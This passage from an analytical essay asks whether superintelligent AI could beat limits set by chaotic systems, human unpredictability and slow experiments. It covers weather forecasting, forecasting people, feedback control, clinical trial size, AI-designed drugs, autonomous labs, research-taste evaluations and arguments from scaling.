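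François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, makes a more radical argument, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in Asia Times. Chollet regards intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and thinks this ratio has an optimum. On this view, increasing intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and a ball that is already very round can get only slightly rounder. He accepts that clever people are not quite at the optimum. He also accepts that machines have better memory and speed, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from tools.

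Smith himself had suggested something similar. He writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics may be like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody can choose a place for lunch much better than a fairly smart person can.

But even if a mind can learn only so much from given evidence, a more capable mind could still use more evidence at once. Smith argues that a team of people can work only with patterns that one member can notice and explain to another, and he suspects that nature contains useful regularities too diffuse for that. His example is language, which AI systems handle well although linguists never found simple laws behind it. AlphaFold may be an even better example. A biologist can easily explain why linked mutations matter, but no team could weigh them all by hand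 across thousands of sequences. Chollet could keep his definition of intelligence by calling AlphaFold just another tool that people use, but it would still be an easier route to protein structures.

### Chaos and the weather

Chaotic systems, such as Amodei's three orbiting bodies, follow fixed rules, but tiny errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially. If the error starts at *δ* (delta) and grows at a rate *λ* (lambda), then after a time *t* it is *δ*e^(*λt*). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some size *Δ*. Setting the two equal and solving for time gives the forecast horizon:

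*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

Here *T* is how far ahead a useful forecast reaches, *δ* is the error in the starting measurement, *Δ* is the largest error the user can tolerate, and *λ* is the rate at which errors grow. Because of the logarithm, ln, even huge improvements in measurement extend the forecast only modestly.

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes *λ* about 0.35 per day. A starting measurement a thousand times better then extends the horizon by ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days, because a thousandfold improvement offsets about ten doublings. To gain another 20 days, forecasters would need measurements a million times better than the original. A cleverer forecaster can build a better model and get more out of the same instruments, but cannot change *λ*, which is a property of the atmosphere. Zhou (2026) likewise argues in *The Limit of Tropical Cyclone Track Predictabilities*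 that, even with a perfect model, the starting error limits how far ahead a cyclone's track can be forecast skilfully.

Better measurements may extend real weather forecasts by less than the formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at small scales, such as inside a thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to larger scales. Better measurements confine the error to smaller scales, where it grows faster, so each improvement gains less time than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the first tenfold improvement gains four days, the next two days, the next one day, and so on. The total gain could never exceed eight days, however good the instruments became. Meteorologists call this kind of limit the "real butterfly effect".

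It is the main reason for the common belief that daily weather can't be forecast more than about two weeks ahead. Researchers at Penn State supported that figure in 2019. They estimated that forecasts for the middle latitudes were reliable for 9 to 10 days and thought new technology might add another four or five days over the coming decades.

AI has since changed forecasting a great deal, mostly within that limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures of skill. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as conventional models. Few people expected this. An older estimate was that forecasting from past data alone would need about 10^30 years of records,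 but the AI models use about 40.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models succeed partly because their training data leave out fine detail. They tested this on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, representing small disturbances. They trained some networks on all the variables at very short intervals, and others on only the slow variables at longer intervals. The networks trained on the coarser data forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately, because their forecast errors grew about eight times more slowly. These networks had learned the average effect of the small disturbances without tracking each one.

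The same team found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave skilful forecasts to 9.3 days, while the version that moves an hour at a time did so only to 2.0 days. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, which gives its errors more chances to build up, so the comparison is less clean than the one in the simplified atmosphere. Still, skipping the detail does seem to be an easier route to predicting large weather patterns.

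In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) question the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to produce forecasts for 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error than the originals. In a smaller set that they adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts retained some skill for 33 days and met the usual standard of usefulness for 27.5 days.

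Nobody can do this for next month's weather, because the method requires knowing the outcome in advance. Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The result still suggests that better starting conditions exist, and that large weather patterns may be more predictable than Lorenz's argument implies. Forecasters would have to find those conditions from the day's observations, and the researchers leave open whether that is possible.

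This is hard to settle partly because AI models do not reproduce the butterfly effect well. Chen and colleagues compared four recent AI models, each of which produces a range of possible forecasts, with a leading physics-based system. The AI models struggled to reproduce the fast early growth of very small errors. The test covered only five days from a single starting date, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same problem in other models. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this fast growth may matter less to large-scale weather than meteorologists think. Alternatively, the models may be too smooth to show where the real limit lies.

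Gains in forecasting the weather two to six weeks ahead have so far been small. In *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) describe a method that learns to correct recurring errors in other forecasting systems. It doubled the average skill of a leading AI system from 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no better than quoting the usual weather for the time of year and 1 means perfect. Their entry still beat six national and international forecasting centres and 34 other teams in a live competition in the autumn of 2025.

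Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning. Even this small gain might decide whether a town has time to evacuate. But a superintelligence would probably still fall far short of predicting the dates of next year's storms.

### Predicting people

Most complex human activities depend more on people than on the weather, and people have proved hard to predict even with a lot of data about them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge. It drew on a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables per family, covering the years until the child was nine, and asked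 them to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it faced. The researchers saw the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest.

The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used modern machine learning. They scored each set of predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best score was about 0.2 for hardship and for grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple four-variable model that the organisers had prepared for comparison did almost as well.

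This is strong evidence that better methods could not get much more out of those data, but weaker evidence that lives are unpredictable in principle. A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and the surveys may have missed things that mattered, such as a helpful neighbour. The study also stopped collecting information six years before the outcomes. Nobody could have foreseen some of what happened in those six years, such as a death or a factory closure, from a nine-year-old's records. Members of the same research group later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that much of the unpredictability would remain even with larger datasets and more complex algorithms.

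Skill helps a little more in forecasting world events. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that forecasts of events such as elections have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to the limit. Smith reports in Asia Times that they predicted AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters at such forecasts, particularly teams of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually compares how well AI models and people estimate the probability of future events. It uses a version of the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. It projected that AI would catch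 up around November 2026, with a wide margin of error. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4.5, so the human lead may already have gone. A narrow AI victory would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If AI scores kept falling well below the superforecasters' level, that would show that people had been further from the limit than they thought.

Unlike the weather, people also react to forecasts. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. A warning about a dangerous epidemic may keep people at home, which makes the epidemic milder than forecast. Traders who learn that a share will be worth more next week buy it now, so the price rises early and the prediction is no longer useful.

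A clever forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reaction to a forecast. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that, under certain conditions, a published election forecast can be correct even though it changes how people vote. Suppose a forecast of *p*% for the favourite makes some of her supporters stay at home, so she gets (66 − 0.2*p*)% of the vote. A forecast of 60% would lead to a result of 54%, but a forecast of 55% would be correct.

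To allow for the effect of publishing an election forecast, the forecaster has to know how voters will react to it, and there may be little data on that, especially if the forecast is the first of its kind. Forecasters who publish at the same time also have to anticipate one another. Keeping a forecast secret avoids these difficulties until somebody acts on it. A fund that secretly predicts a rise in a share still pushes the price up when it buys. Opponents are even harder to predict, because a rival company or an army may change its plans because it expects someone to predict them. If an opponent chooses at random, as a good poker player sometimes does, even a perfect reasoner can work out only the probability of each choice.

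### Control without prediction

Engineers often manage systems that they cannot predict. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting when someone will open a window. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Likewise, a vaccine protects people without anyone having to predict who will be exposed to the virus or when. Gwern quotes a remark, attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

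Feedback can control even exponentially growing errors if it is quick enough. Errors that double every two days grow by about 41% in one day, so a controller that removes 30% of the error each day can hold it steady indefinitely without predicting beyond the next day. Some people with diabetes wear a device that works this way. A sensor measures their blood sugar every few minutes and a pump adjusts the insulin, although nobody could accurately predict their blood sugar for the coming month.

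Gwern adds that people can change a problem instead of solving it. A robot that navigates a warehouse poorly does well once someone paints lines or sticks barcodes on the floor. This is a shortcut because the robot no longer needs a skill that might have taken it years to acquire. Changing the problem also weakens the argument from unpredictability, because it can let people reach a goal with less forecasting. A company that wants reliable electricity does not need to forecast every cloud over its solar panels if it can buy enough batteries.

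To control something, however, you must be able to measure what matters, act before the damage is done, and intervene strongly enough to make a difference. Von Neumann hoped that computers would make it possible to control the weather, but more than 70 years later nobody can steer a hurricane. Small pushes do change a chaotic system, but using them to steer a storm depends on prediction, because without a good forecast nobody knows which push will send it out to sea and which will send it towards a city.

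The number of things to control also matters. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea that reaching a goal usually means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. A thermostat has one variable and one way to adjust it, while a hospital manager has thousands of variables, many of which nobody measures, and correcting one can disturb others. If a hospital shortens its waiting list by discharging patients earlier, some of them may come back sicker.

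Living things and people may also resist. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and influenza changes enough that manufacturers have to update the vaccine regularly. A company that finds a way around a competitor's patent can expect the competitor to respond. A more intelligent controller might stay ahead, but it would have to keep working at it, whereas the thermostat's owner can leave the device alone.

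In medicine, much depends on how soon a drug's effects appear. If a drug raises a patient's blood pressure within a week, a doctor can lower the dose without either of them having predicted the problem. If the drug causes cancer ten years later, lowering the dose then does not help the patient.

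## How far reasoning can replace experiments

If a scientist could work out from existing knowledge that a drug will cause cancer after ten years of use, nobody would have to take it that long to find out. Some writers on AI expect systems far more intelligent than people to make such predictions often, because they think people draw too few conclusions from the data they already have.

### Learning more from the same data

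Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes this case with a short story. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and people as gifted as Einstein are a thousand times as common as in reality. One night, stars begin to flicker once a second in what looks like a code. The message lasts about seven weeks and comes to four million bits, less data than an ordinary photograph. Scientists recognise a kind of picture and conclude that it shows either objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. A second picture arrives ten years later and rules out the automaton. Physicists have to revise their equations after the third, and by the fifth they know almost exactly what to expect.

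Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it. On average, one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But that limit is high, since twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million.

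Yudkowsky claims only that a superintelligence watching the video of the apple would consider general relativity, perhaps as a less likely theory than Newton's. The video could not show that general relativity was more likely, because the two theories' predictions for an apple near the ground differ by about one part in a billion. The geniuses in his story also needed the second picture to settle their dispute.

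*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It grants that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for experiments, just as a faster car does not shorten the time a shopper spends in the shop.

The supplement then lists ways to shorten the wait. A good thinker may notice that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many tests at once and untangle the results afterwards. Another option is to build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. Doctors who can't wait for a laboratory to identify a bacterium do this when they prescribe an antibiotic that kills most of the likely ones. This approach works when the possibilities are few and one action covers them all.

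The supplement cites the Human Genome Project, which finished in thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. The project itself saved little time, but the methods kept improving, and a laboratory can now read a person's genome in about a day. People used their intelligence to speed up the slow step, as the supplement predicts, but they still had to read the DNA.

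### General relativity before the eclipse

Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915. On 29 May 1919, British astronomers photographed stars near the sun during a total eclipse and found that the sun's gravity bent their light by roughly the amount he had predicted. The supplement argues that careful thinkers did not need to wait for this result, because the theory already explained the orbit of Mercury.

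That argument is largely right. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, and Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds of this movement per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein's equations gave that amount, and they contained nothing he could have adjusted to get it. A theory that passes such a test deserves a good deal of confidence, even if the measurement came before the theory.

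Einstein could do without a new experiment in 1915 partly because astronomers had already measured the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Urbain Le Verrier discovered it in 1859 using records of Mercury crossing the face of the sun, some of them from the 1690s, and Simon Newcomb refined the figure in 1882. Einstein also built on decades of experiments with light, electricity and magnetism.

The supplement says the theory waited eight years for its test, presumably counting from 1911, when Einstein first asked astronomers to look for the bending of starlight. He then predicted 0.83 arcseconds, about half the 1.75 that his finished theory gives. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso checked an intermediate version against old observations of Mercury and got 18 arcseconds instead of 43, a mismatch he later gave as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. So Einstein had the wrong theory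 for about half of those eight years, and old data helped him see it.

Other physicists had elegant theories that failed. Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity in 1913 that was simpler than Einstein's and that Einstein took seriously, but it predicted that Mercury's orbit would shift in the wrong direction. Lord Kelvin thought atoms were rings of swirling ether. In the 1970s, physicists proposed an attractive way to unify three of the fundamental forces. It implied that protons decay, but experiments in the 1980s did not detect decays at the predicted rate.

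Le Verrier's own predictions show the risk of relying on reasoning without observation. In 1846 he explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of where he had said it would be. In 1859 he explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. The reasoning was about as good in both cases, and astronomers had to use telescopes to find out which planet was real. A more capable reasoner might have thought of general relativity then as an alternative to Vulcan, but would still have had a reason to look for the planet.

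### When several explanations fit

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the data fit several hypotheses equally well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why more thought does not solve this problem. The odds of one hypothesis against another after an observation are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the first hypothesis made that observation than the second did. If both made it equally probable, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change.

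A reasoner can still prefer the simpler hypothesis, as Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner does by giving simpler hypotheses more weight from the start. This has worked well in physics, because many laws of nature are short equations. It works less well for the human body, which evolution built from whatever parts were available.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The irregular beats might have been killing them, or a badly damaged heart might have caused both the irregular beats and the deaths. Many doctors believed the first explanation and prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats. A large American trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. After about ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking the placebo. A cleverer doctor would have taken the second explanation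 more seriously and might have suspected that the drugs were dangerous, but could hardly have been sure without a trial.

Better reasoning helps researchers a great deal in choosing what to test. Suppose two explanations of a disease, A and B, are equally likely. One experiment gives a positive result 60% of the time if A is true and 50% of the time if B is true. After a positive result, the probability of A is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. Another experiment gives a positive result 90% of the time if A is true and 10% of the time if B is true, so a positive result raises the probability of A to 90%. A researcher would have to repeat the first experiment about a hundred times to become that confident.

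A more intelligent researcher is more likely to think of the second experiment, which could save years. But until the result arrives, even a perfect reasoner has to keep the probability at 50%, because the result is equally likely to raise it to 90% or lower it to 10%, which average to 50%.

Good experimental design can also answer many questions at once. If one of 1,000 bottles is contaminated and a test takes a week, testing the bottles one after another would take almost ten years on average. Numbering them in binary, which takes ten digits, makes it possible to find the contaminated bottle in one week with ten simultaneous tests. The first test uses a mixture of drops from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second uses every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the contaminated bottle's number, 1 if the test is positive and 0 if it is negative.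 Getting the answer any sooner would require a faster test.

### How many patients a trial needs

A drug trial compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who do not. The number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of patients who die without the drug and *p*₂ the share who die with it. The number 7.85 comes from two conventions. A trial should have only a 5% chance of finding a difference if the drug has no effect (5% significance), and an 80% chance of finding one if the drug has the expected effect (80% power).

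If a drug lowers deaths from 10% to 8%, the sample-size formula gives about 3,200 patients per group, compared with about 135 if it lowers them to 2%. The effect is four times as large, which alone would make the trial 16 times smaller. The rest of the reduction comes from outcomes varying less when deaths are rare. This is why Amodei expects better drugs to shorten trials.

How much time this saves depends on how soon the outcome appears. Suppose hospitals can enrol 100 patients a month and the researchers count deaths during the first year of treatment. The trial of the weaker drug takes about 76 months, including 64 to find the patients, while the trial of the better drug takes about 15. If the researchers count deaths over five years instead, the trials take about 124 and 63 months. The better drug therefore shortens the trial by four-fifths when patients are followed for one year, but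 by only about half when they are followed for five. No drug could bring the five-year trial below 60 months, because each patient must be followed for that long.

A small trial is also worse at detecting harm. If none of 135 patients has a particular side effect, the researchers can rule out only rates above about 1 in 45. However effective the drug is, they would need about 3,000 patients on it to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 in 1,000.

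Researchers can sometimes measure an earlier sign of the outcome. The amount of HIV in the blood predicts who will develop AIDS, so trials of HIV drugs can finish within a year or so. But researchers first had to establish that link by following many patients until they fell ill. In cancer, the early sign is often tumour growth. *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, in a global trial, the drug ivonescimab with chemotherapy delayed the progression of lung cancer compared with the established drug Keytruda with chemotherapy, but it was still uncertain whether patients would live longer.

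### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Enough AI-designed drugs have now entered human trials to give a first impression of how often they succeed. Trials usually have three phases, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* describes using FDA figures. The table compares the usual success rates with those of AI-designed drugs.

| Phase | What it tests, and on how many people | Usual success rate | AI-designed drugs |
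|---|---|---|---|
| I | Safety and dose; 20 to 100 | 40–65%, or about 70% according to the FDA | 21 of 24 by the end of 2023 |
| II | First signs of benefit; up to several hundred | Estimates from 26% to 40% | About 40%, from a smaller number of drugs |
| III | Benefit and safety on a larger scale; 300 to 3,000 | 25–30% | Too few results for a rate |

The figures for AI-designed drugs come from a 2024 analysis that *Redefining drug discovery* summarises. With only 24 drugs, the true success rate in Phase I could be from about 70% to 95%. The advantage might therefore be large or, if the FDA's figure is the right comparison, close to zero. The estimates for Phase II also differ too much to show whether AI-designed drugs do better there.

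*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a plausible explanation for the pattern. Phase I mostly tests whether people tolerate a molecule and how the body absorbs and removes it, while Phase II tests whether acting on a particular target helps patients. AI seems good at designing molecules that pass Phase I but has not yet improved the choice of targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a more sceptical explanation from Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

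Better results in Phase I alone would not transform medicine. According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, about 7.9% of drugs entering Phase I eventually win approval, and the median time in clinical development is 8.3 years. If the Phase I success rate rose to 88% and nothing else changed, about 10% to 17% would win approval, depending on the usual rate one starts from.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has gone further in trials than most AI-designed drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, this took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, and Phase I began in 2021. In a later trial with 71 patients, those on higher doses had larger improvements in lung capacity. Wu (2026), in *AI制药为何仍不能颠覆药物研发？* (roughly, "Why can AI still not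 transform drug development?"), reports that Phase III started in July 2026. AI may have saved Insilico about three years before human trials, but those trials have since taken five years, and Phase III, the largest, is not finished.

Other AI-designed drugs have failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion Pharmaceuticals' REC-994, which showed limited efficacy, and a programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's results suggested the approach worked poorly. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, adds Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS, which never got past an early trial.

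No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. Its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered. Santoro (2026) describes 2026 as the first year in which a meaningful group of AI-designed drugs reaches Phase III. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited".

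These results are weak evidence about what today's AI could do. Most of the drugs were developed when the tools were much less capable, and a drug that a model designs this year will probably not finish Phase III until the 2030s. This delay makes it hard for either side to settle the argument with data.

### Simulation as a substitute

A good enough simulation would remove the wait. The supplement mentions robots that learn to move by training partly or even entirely in simulation. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its laboratories rely on computer models to check that the weapons would still work. Scientists there can trust the models because they understand the physics well and can compare the results with data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions.

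A smaller success came in 2008, when the FDA accepted a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests of programs that control insulin pumps. Developers still had to test the pumps on people. Researchers had spent decades studying how the body handles sugar and insulin, and they could check the model's predictions against measurements from real patients within hours.

To trust a simulation of a new drug, researchers would need to know how often the simulation's earlier predictions had come true, including predictions made before anyone knew the outcome. The earlier cases would also have to resemble the new one. That is a serious obstacle for a drug that works in an entirely new way. A simulation would be most useful for such a drug, but researchers would also have the least data to check it against.

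For slow diseases, developers have to wait years for the outcomes that would test a simulation, but they may have to do this only once. If the simulation correctly predicted the five-year results of many different drugs, they could use it for later drugs of the same kinds without waiting again.

Researchers are some way from replacing experiments with reasoning. Zhao Yu, a computational scientist whom Wu interviewed, hopes that "virtual patients" could replace some animal tests and part of the human trials. His team and Peking University Cancer Hospital began a virtual clinical trial five years ago. It has finished, but they had not published the results by July 2026. Zhao thinks companies invest too little in modelling disease compared with designing molecules. Wu cites a finding that fewer than 24% of AI drug companies use AI to study human disease biology before clinical trials.

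### Laboratories that run themselves

When experiments are unavoidable, AI can at least shorten the time between them. In an autonomous laboratory, a program chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the program uses the result to choose the next one.

In a study published in 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments over eight days of almost continuous work to find a better catalyst for producing hydrogen from water with light. It found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. In early 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of one method of making proteins by about 40%.

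Judging the results of experiments can be harder than producing them. Running an automated laboratory day and night achieves little if its program misreads the measurements. In 2023, a team in California reported that its automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 planned materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the system had misidentified many of its products and had made no new materials.

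These laboratories have mostly worked on reactions that take minutes or hours, where robots can remove much of the delay. Robots would help much less in a study where mice have to grow old. *The Next Inflection Is the Lab* (Pouladian, 2026) describes a more ambitious project at Discovery Loop, a company that Jeff Dean, a leading engineer, left Google to co-found in August 2026. The company aims to automate complex experiments from beginning to end but has yet to show results.

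### Choosing experiments in AI research

AI research offers the best measurements so far of how well AI chooses experiments, because its experiments are quick and run on computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI wrote the code in every attempt. This separated skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

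The researchers also recruited 24 human experts. At least two tried each task, with the same coding assistant and the same limit of 40 hours on one AI chip. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt, so it could match in about 17 hours of chip time what took the best expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied so much between tasks. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

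Part of this skill is replacing experiments with thought. A model that predicts results well can skip experiments with obvious outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results of earlier experiments. They repeated some experiments to estimate how much of the error came from chance, which no model could avoid. The best models' error was about halfway between that minimum and the error from guessing the previous result again.

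When an older model, Opus 5.0, was made to keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true gain could be zero. It also began to write down its predictions in advance and to decide what result would make it abandon an experiment.

The models' advantage lay mostly in speed. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a genuinely new component. The human experts had none either, so this is weak evidence about whether people are more original. Forty hours on one chip may also be too little for anyone to invent much.

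The strongest experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from chance. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check. Skipping this check does little harm when another attempt takes an hour, but in a drug programme it could lead a company into years of trials based on a lucky result.

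The tasks also had a clear score, which usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When the researchers hid the scoring method from the models in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half. Four tasks are too few to be sure how large the drop is, but a drop would be expected if models depend on quick and reliable feedback.

TasteVal gave every participant a problem to solve, so it did not test how well they choose problems. Researchers at Anthropic built a test of that skill from 92 pairs of research proposals in AI safety. They estimate that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so even experts often disagree about which proposal is better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals based on the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The AI systems chose similar broad directions but were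 far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests use human choices as the standard, so a model would lose marks for ideas better than the researchers' own.

Nobody has shown that the advantage in TasteVal carries over to slow physical experiments. Ten six-month animal studies run one after another would take five years. If the advantage did carry over, a researcher would need 2.3 times fewer studies and could finish in a little over two years. But the advantage may be smaller for animal studies, because many failed ones are never published, while models have been trained on a great deal of material about AI experiments, including code and detailed results.

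Slow experiments also give a fast thinker more time to think. The supplement gives the example of space probes, which engineers plan with great care because they can't quickly launch another. A system with six months between results could reread the whole literature and compare thousands of designs before choosing the next study. That would help most when researchers need many experiments to reach an answer, and least when only a single long trial can provide it.

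## Whether scaled ability extends to messy work

In TasteVal, an AI system could usually find out in less than ten minutes how good its solution was. Someone running a drug programme may wait years to find out, and the rest of the work is also messy. Very little AI training resembles this kind of work. People who expect AI to find shortcuts in it are assuming that the ability developers built up on other tasks, mostly by scaling, will carry over.

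### Why shortcuts might come from scaling

The best-known reason to expect this comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers spent years programming in what strong players know, and then lost to a machine that searched enormous numbers of moves. Much the same happened in Go and speech recognition.

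Sutton attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, much more becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the others. He also thinks the world is too complicated for researchers to write down what a mind needs to know about it, so they should build systems that can discover that knowledge for themselves.

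If that holds for drug development, a general learner with enough computing power would find the methods experts use without being taught them, along with some that people have missed. But Sutton's examples show which methods work best when there is plenty to learn from. Chess and Go have exact rules and allow unlimited practice, and speech researchers had large collections of transcribed recordings. Drug development depends on results from five-year trials, and cheaper computing does not produce more of them.

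Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, has a different reason for expecting very general ability. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that can master almost anything. His evidence is the human brain, which evolved for life on the savannah but also let people invent farming, science and rockets. A person can learn to steer a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours' practice, without any redesign of the brain. Byrnes expects a future AI to learn any job the same way.

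He does not expect today's language models to become that AI, however far companies scale them. In his view, researchers are making up for the missing core with computing power and laborious work on one skill after another. So his argument supports the idea that a machine could find its own way through messy work, but not that scaling will produce such a machine. To the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful algorithm, he answered that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize. Somebody proved it in November 2026, using language models. The proof fits his point that a valuable answer can stay undiscovered for a long time, but it makes it harder to believe his expectation that language models will be just one more research tool in the search for a new kind of AI.

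Erdil also takes the brain as proof that a suitable algorithm exists. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he notes that the algorithm has to fit in the genome, so it must be smaller than 100 megabytes. He then estimates how hard it would be to find. Evolution cannot have used more than about 10^45 calculations, while AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen powers, giving a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this because the model might be wrong, then adds that the real chance should be higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

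### How much a job contains

Erdil differs from the optimists mainly over what people do at work. He told Patel in 2025 that nobody's job consists of booking flights. Even travel agents spend most of their time on other things, so a system that books flights perfectly would not replace them. Patel replied that the rest of what people do on a computer is made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil answered that everything anyone does is made up of simple body movements, and the hard part is putting them together.

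Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides some support for this. Its staff tried to list the tasks involved in research at a leading AI company and came up with more than sixty, in six categories.

Besiroglu also made an estimate from the abilities AI had already gained. In the same interview, he said that AI had acquired roughly one major ability every three years, such as playing complex games, using language or reasoning, and that each had taken about a thousand times more computing power than the last. He thought computing power could grow another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before data centres and chip factories took up a sizable share of world output. At a thousandfold per ability, that would leave room for about one more. But this estimate depends on what counts as an ability. Someone who counted programming, translation and mathematics separately would have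 found AI gaining abilities much faster.

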